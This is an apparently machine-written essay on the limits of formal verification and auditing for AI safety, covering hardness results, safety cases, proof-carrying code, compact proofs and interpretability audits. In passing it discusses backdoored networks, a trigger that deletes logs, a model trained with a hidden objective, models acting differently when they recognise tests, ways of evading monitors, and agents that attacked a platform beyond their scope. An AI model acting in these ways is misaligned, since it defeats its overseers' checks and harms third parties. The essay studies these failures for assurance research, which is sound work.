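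This works against an undetectable backdoor because the defender never has to decide whether the model has one. But it requires knowing what kind of function the model should compute. The sum of bits has a simple structure that links its value on one input to its values on others. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the behaviour of a language model.

Removal can also disable behaviour the developer wants to keep. In the toy network that deletes its logs, both the backdoor and the administrator's command affect only unusual requests. If both are rare enough, a label that is accurate on average can be wrong about both, so a method of this kind might disable the command along with the backdoor. The method would also leave in place a hazard that appears on common inputs, because it preserves average behaviour, which would include that hazard.

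## From hardness results to safety assurance

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer or regulator needs to know whether it is safe enough. The hardness results suggest an argument that verification can't settle this:

1. Assurance requires showing that the network contains no hazardous mechanism.
2. An auditor can state formally what counts as hazardous.
3. Deciding whether a network contains such a mechanism is intractable in general.
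4. So no efficient auditor can certify every safe network and never certify an unsafe one.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, similarly argues that a verification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A procedure is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, this limit follows from the hardness of verification, assuming P ≠ NP. For architectures that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models fall under the ReLU result because they have fixed context windows and limited precision.

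Agarwal also describes a statistical barrier that would supposedly remain even if P = NP. Suppose a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and is safe if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so an auditor who tests only other inputs can't tell them apart. But this barrier applies only to auditors who can't do more than test inputs. An auditor with the weights can read θ from them. If P = NP, such an auditor could also decide in polynomial time whether a given ReLU network can reach an unsafe output, so complexity is the only obstacle for an auditor with full access.

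*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives the same three-way conflict from different theorems, but notes that some specifications are tractable to verify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) concludes from hardness results that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept risks they can't verify, or find new methods. Whether developers face that choice depends on whether the argument's premises hold.

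### Does assurance need such a broad claim?

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may succeed without showing that the model is free of hazardous mechanisms. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for a "cyber inability" argument. If a model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack, it doesn't matter whether it contains a mechanism disposed to attempt one. This argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

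A developer can also put a check outside the network. In the toy network that deletes its logs, the code word and the date together trigger a deletion without an administrator's signature. Suppose a short, separate program controls the logs and deletes them only if the network outputs 1 and the request has a valid signature. On the request (1, 1, 0), the network still outputs 1, but the program doesn't delete the logs. Anyone can verify by reading the program that it never deletes logs without a valid signature, and this holds for any network connected to it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building such checks into secure hardware for drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI. The approach suits hazards that have to pass through a checkpoint with a clear rule, but harmful advice to a user doesn't pass through one.

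Another option is to bound the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) accepts a reliable upper bound on this probability as a safety guarantee. Its example is a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention, which suggests that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. However, a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test 37% of the time, so 95% confidence requires about three million miles without intervention. A bound of one harmful answer per million requests may also be too weak for a language model, because a model that answers a billion requests a day could meet it and still give 1,000 harmful answers daily. A bound estimated from tests also assumes that future requests will resemble the tests, which may not hold if an attacker knows an input that triggers harmful behavior.

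A bound can cover triggers if the auditor considers only triggers of a certain form. Wurm describes a procedure by Pham and Sun that combines random sampling with calculated bounds on the network's outputs to certify that no trigger of a given shape exceeds a given success rate. This guarantee is much weaker than one that the network has no backdoor, but it may be enough for an image classifier that faces a known kind of attack.

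A claim about a single network can also be too narrow. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. He cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued partly because its peers were doing it. An audit of one agent in isolation could miss such behaviour.

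### Writing down what counts as hazardous

A verifier can't check a property until someone defines it, which is fairly easy for some hazards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user and the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the auditor needs a reliable way to tell what the chatbot believes.

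Deception raises the same difficulty. Two models could give the same false answers to the same questions, one because it learned them as facts and the other because it learned the true answers but outputs false ones. A specification that refers only to inputs and outputs can't distinguish these models. Agarwal's theorems cover only input-output properties, so they don't apply to deception in this sense. To state the difference formally, an auditor would have to define which activations represent what the model takes to be true. Nobody has a definition that works in general, so auditors can't write the specification that verification would require, regardless of how hard it would be to check.

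Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications in which a trained component recognises a concept that people can't define. A proof would then guarantee only that the system satisfies this component, even where the component is wrong. Experiments by Ladner and Althoff suggest that the features now available are too unstable to use in such specifications. They tested nine interpretable stand-ins from five families of language models, comparing the 20 most active features before and after changes to a sentence. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.27 to 0.70 in each stand-in's worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left 0.05 to 0.38. Some of the change may come from the models themselves. Stability alone wouldn't be enough either, since a stand-in that activated the same harmless-looking features for every input would be stable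 but useless.

A specification can also go out of date. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may emerge later. The developer would then want a different specification, and a proof that the system meets the old one would not show that it meets the new one.

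Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI can help write it, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. This helps when people can judge those cases, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of a model's beliefs, because competing definitions would disagree about the model's internals.

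### Allowing the answer "unknown"

Agarwal's verifier must answer either "aligned" or "unaligned". An incomplete verifier, which may also answer "unknown", can be fast and never wrong. But a verifier that always answered "unknown" would also be fast and never wrong, so the value of an incomplete verifier depends on how many useful networks it can certify. The hardness theorems don't establish that number. The verification competition showed that current tools can settle most narrow claims about small networks but can't handle large language models.

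A developer who gets the answer "unknown" can also change the network and try again. A regulator could then allow only certified systems, though this would keep some safe ones off the market. The argument's conclusion that no perfect test exists for arbitrary networks is correct, but regulators could still require developers to build networks that the test can certify.

### Asking the developer for a proof

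The auditor's work becomes much easier if someone else finds the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring AI systems to be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Finding a proof may mean searching an exponentially large space, but checking one is quick. They point to a 300-line Python checker for a standard library of mathematics, which runs in time proportional to the proof's length. The auditor has to trust the checker, the specification and the hardware, but not the developer or the AI that wrote the proof.

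Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which a network learned to add numbers, an automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a verification tool proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the program has to replace the network in use. They expect no loss of performance from such replacements, but addition has an exact one-line definition, and the example offers little evidence that a language model could be replaced without loss. Its abilities may not fit into any program short enough to verify.

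They also argue that every safe system has a proof of its safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof, and a computer has only finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. But this argument puts no limit on the proof's length. Unless NP = co-NP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without a short proof. If a developer can't produce a proof, the system may be unsafe, it may be safe but its shortest proof too long, or the developer may not have searched well enough.

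*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a different limit. No fixed sound verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases are complex enough, where a case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper recommends proof-based verification in response, but a checker for one fixed formal system is itself a fixed verifier, so the limit still applies when proofs are supplied. For a single network with finitely many inputs, trying every input would settle whether it complies, so the practical obstacle is the length of that check.

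Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof concise enough for people to read is at level 10. Only levels 8 and above give the strong guarantees they want.

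The guarantee can apply to what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. Suppose a language model translates a program into another programming language. The verifier has to check that the two programs behave the same way and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. A backdoor in the language model can't do much damage if a proof covers every property that matters, so nobody has to search the model for one. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, but the AI can write the translation and its proof together, and the verifier can reject any translation that lacks a proof.

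### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics mostly object to the model of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone can collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of general AI, partly because systems limited to such software wouldn't be competitive. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who earlier thought that a provably safe design might need an infeasible amount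 of computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that relies on it holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The guarantee is still meaningful for short tasks, provided someone can justify the value of ε.

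They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate world model, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models are too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's model needs to be accurate only about the parts of the world its plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover every way harm could happen. The AI's world model may also be as hard to read as the rest of its network.

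The objections are strongest for harm that occurs through effects on human bodies or societies. They are much weaker for program translation, where the world model consists of assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. Both proposals recommend starting with such digital systems.

### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

Most of the proposals so far avoid analyzing the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results about trained transformers directly. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. By examining the weights, they found that each model's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They then tried to use this explanation to prove how often the model is right.

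The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't harm the output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the model works to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

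| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of the tricks | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

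The trick in the last row shows how understanding a model can tighten a bound with little extra computation. Suppose two parts of a model contribute f and g to a score, and both depend on a number y. If y = 0, then f = 0 and g = 10. If y = 1, then f = 10 and g = 0, so the total is 10 in both cases. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines values that never occur together. If the proof first adds the part of g that depends on y to f, it gets the correct answer, 10. This requires noticing that g depends mainly on y.

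Without such understanding, a guarantee can become worthless. Gross and colleagues closely approximated one important matrix with a simple pattern, but when they approximated each of the matrices that make it up, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof that can't rule out matching signs has to allow for 100. Further layers can multiply the gap. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a trained network.

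An accuracy bound also does not by itself establish that a hazard is absent. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the typical model is wrong on only about 13,000. A single input is enough for a hidden trigger, and in this example only the proof that involved running the model on every input accounted for each one. A compact proof could still rule out a rare hazard if its bound for the relevant inputs were tight enough to exclude every failure, but that would require an almost complete explanation of how the model handles those inputs.

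*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to judge explanations. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. This test is useful even when the bound is too weak for assurance.

### What AI theorem provers change

Later researchers extended compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs, so far done by hand, as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI should now make this much easier. The best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite in their 2023 proposal was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard library. The Anthropic model that proved Valiant's conjecture in 2026 also formally verified its own proof.

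Current verifiers miss some short proofs that a strong prover can find, because the verifiers' methods are too narrow. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if its input assigns 101 tasks to 100 processors, with no processor doing more than one. No such assignment exists, so the network never outputs 1. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the form of reasoning behind standard SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps for problems of this type. A prover that can reason by counting can prove this in a few lines, since 101 tasks would require 101 processors.

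But no prover can find a proof shorter than the shortest one its proof system allows, and nobody knows how long the shortest proofs are for safety claims about trained language models. AI provers' success in mathematics is weak evidence that these proofs are short, because mathematicians tend to study statements with structure that a proof can use. If the errors in a trained network cancel for no describable reason, as Gross and colleagues suspect, a proof may have to account for them weight by weight. AI provers also don't solve the specification problem, because they can prove a claim about deception only after someone has stated it.

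### Checking a proof by asking questions

An auditor can sometimes check a proof that is too long to read by using an interactive proof, in which the auditor asks random questions and a powerful but untrusted prover answers them. Around 1990, theorists discovered that this works even for claims that something does not exist, such as a solution to a formula.

The auditor first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and "and" becomes multiplication. The formula has no solution exactly when the polynomial's values over all assignments of 0s and 1s add up to zero. The check then goes one variable at a time:

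1. The prover sends the total as a polynomial in the first variable alone.
2. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to zero, the claimed total.
3. The auditor replaces the first variable with a random number, and the value of the prover's polynomial there becomes the new claim.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable, and the auditor finally checks the last claim by evaluating the original polynomial once.

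A prover who starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the false one. For 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, with arithmetic modulo a prime above 2³⁰⁰, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻⁸⁴.

An interactive proof leaves the auditor little work, but the prover may have to add up 2³⁰⁰ values, which is infeasible. Interactive proofs therefore help when a developer has completed a long but feasible verification that the auditor doesn't want to repeat. Zero-knowledge proofs, a related method, could also let a developer prove a claim without revealing the model's weights, but they don't make an infeasible search feasible either.

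The guarantee also depends on the auditor following the protocol exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier in a similar exchange and finds that the formal guarantees don't carry over automatically, because the model may fail to recognise valid answers or spot errors. The paper's strong results came on chemistry and physics questions where the verifier already knew enough to challenge the answers. Such exchanges may improve an audit, but auditors would have to measure their reliability, since no theorem guarantees it.

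### Building networks that are easier to check

Adolfi and colleagues (2024) warned against treating reverse-engineering after training as a shortcut to safety. They suggested that tractable methods would need restricted architectures or extra knowledge about a network's structure. A developer can provide both by planning for verification from the start, although this can reduce accuracy, as it did in the earlier example of image classifiers trained for provable robustness.

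Dividing a system into parts can make the search for a proof much shorter. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. Searching all strings of 40 binary symbols means checking about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate searches of 20 symbols each involve only about two million in total. To benefit, the developer needs a claim that connects the parts, such as "the first part never passes on an unsigned request". Engineers write ordinary software with such divisions, but training a neural network doesn't normally produce them.

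Interpretable stand-ins could supply some structure. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* favours crosscoders, whose features are shared across layers, over sparse autoencoders, whose features belong to a single layer. Shared features should make it easier to write one proof for several layers, but in the paper's experiments crosscoders reproduced the deeper layers less accurately.

Training for verification can make a stand-in simpler as well as more faithful. The sparse autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff retrained for GPT-2 averaged 13.9 active features, 81% fewer than before. Adjusting the autoencoder through a small set of extra parameters also helped, and this would reduce the compute needed for retraining. Ladner and Althoff hope eventually to verify a whole model by passing the set of possible activations from one layer to the next. The guarantee for each layer would then account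 for errors in the previous one, which their current layer-by-layer method does not do.

### What laboratories' audits claim

The laboratories' best-known interpretability audits provide evidence that auditors can find hazards. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

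Such a test also helps to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a similar hidden objective. If the audit would detect one 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. But three successes out of three don't establish a detection rate that high. Even if the teams' results were independent, a rate as low as 37% would be compatible with them at 95% confidence, and a clean result would then lower the chance only to about 6.5%. A clean audit is therefore some evidence that a hazard is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether real hazards are as easy to find as planted ones.

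This evidence is weaker when models recognise that they are being tested. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Großmann cites 2026 research in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. He also cites audits of deployed monitoring systems that found gaps in coverage and ways to evade the monitoring. Developers can fix these specific weaknesses, but the audits don't rule out others.

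According to Ladner and Althoff, methods that trace circuits in the model itself don't yet scale to frontier language models, so researchers trace them in a version of the model that replaces parts of it with interpretable stand-ins. If a stand-in omits part of the model's computation, an auditor can examine all of the stand-in's features and still miss a hazard in the omitted part.
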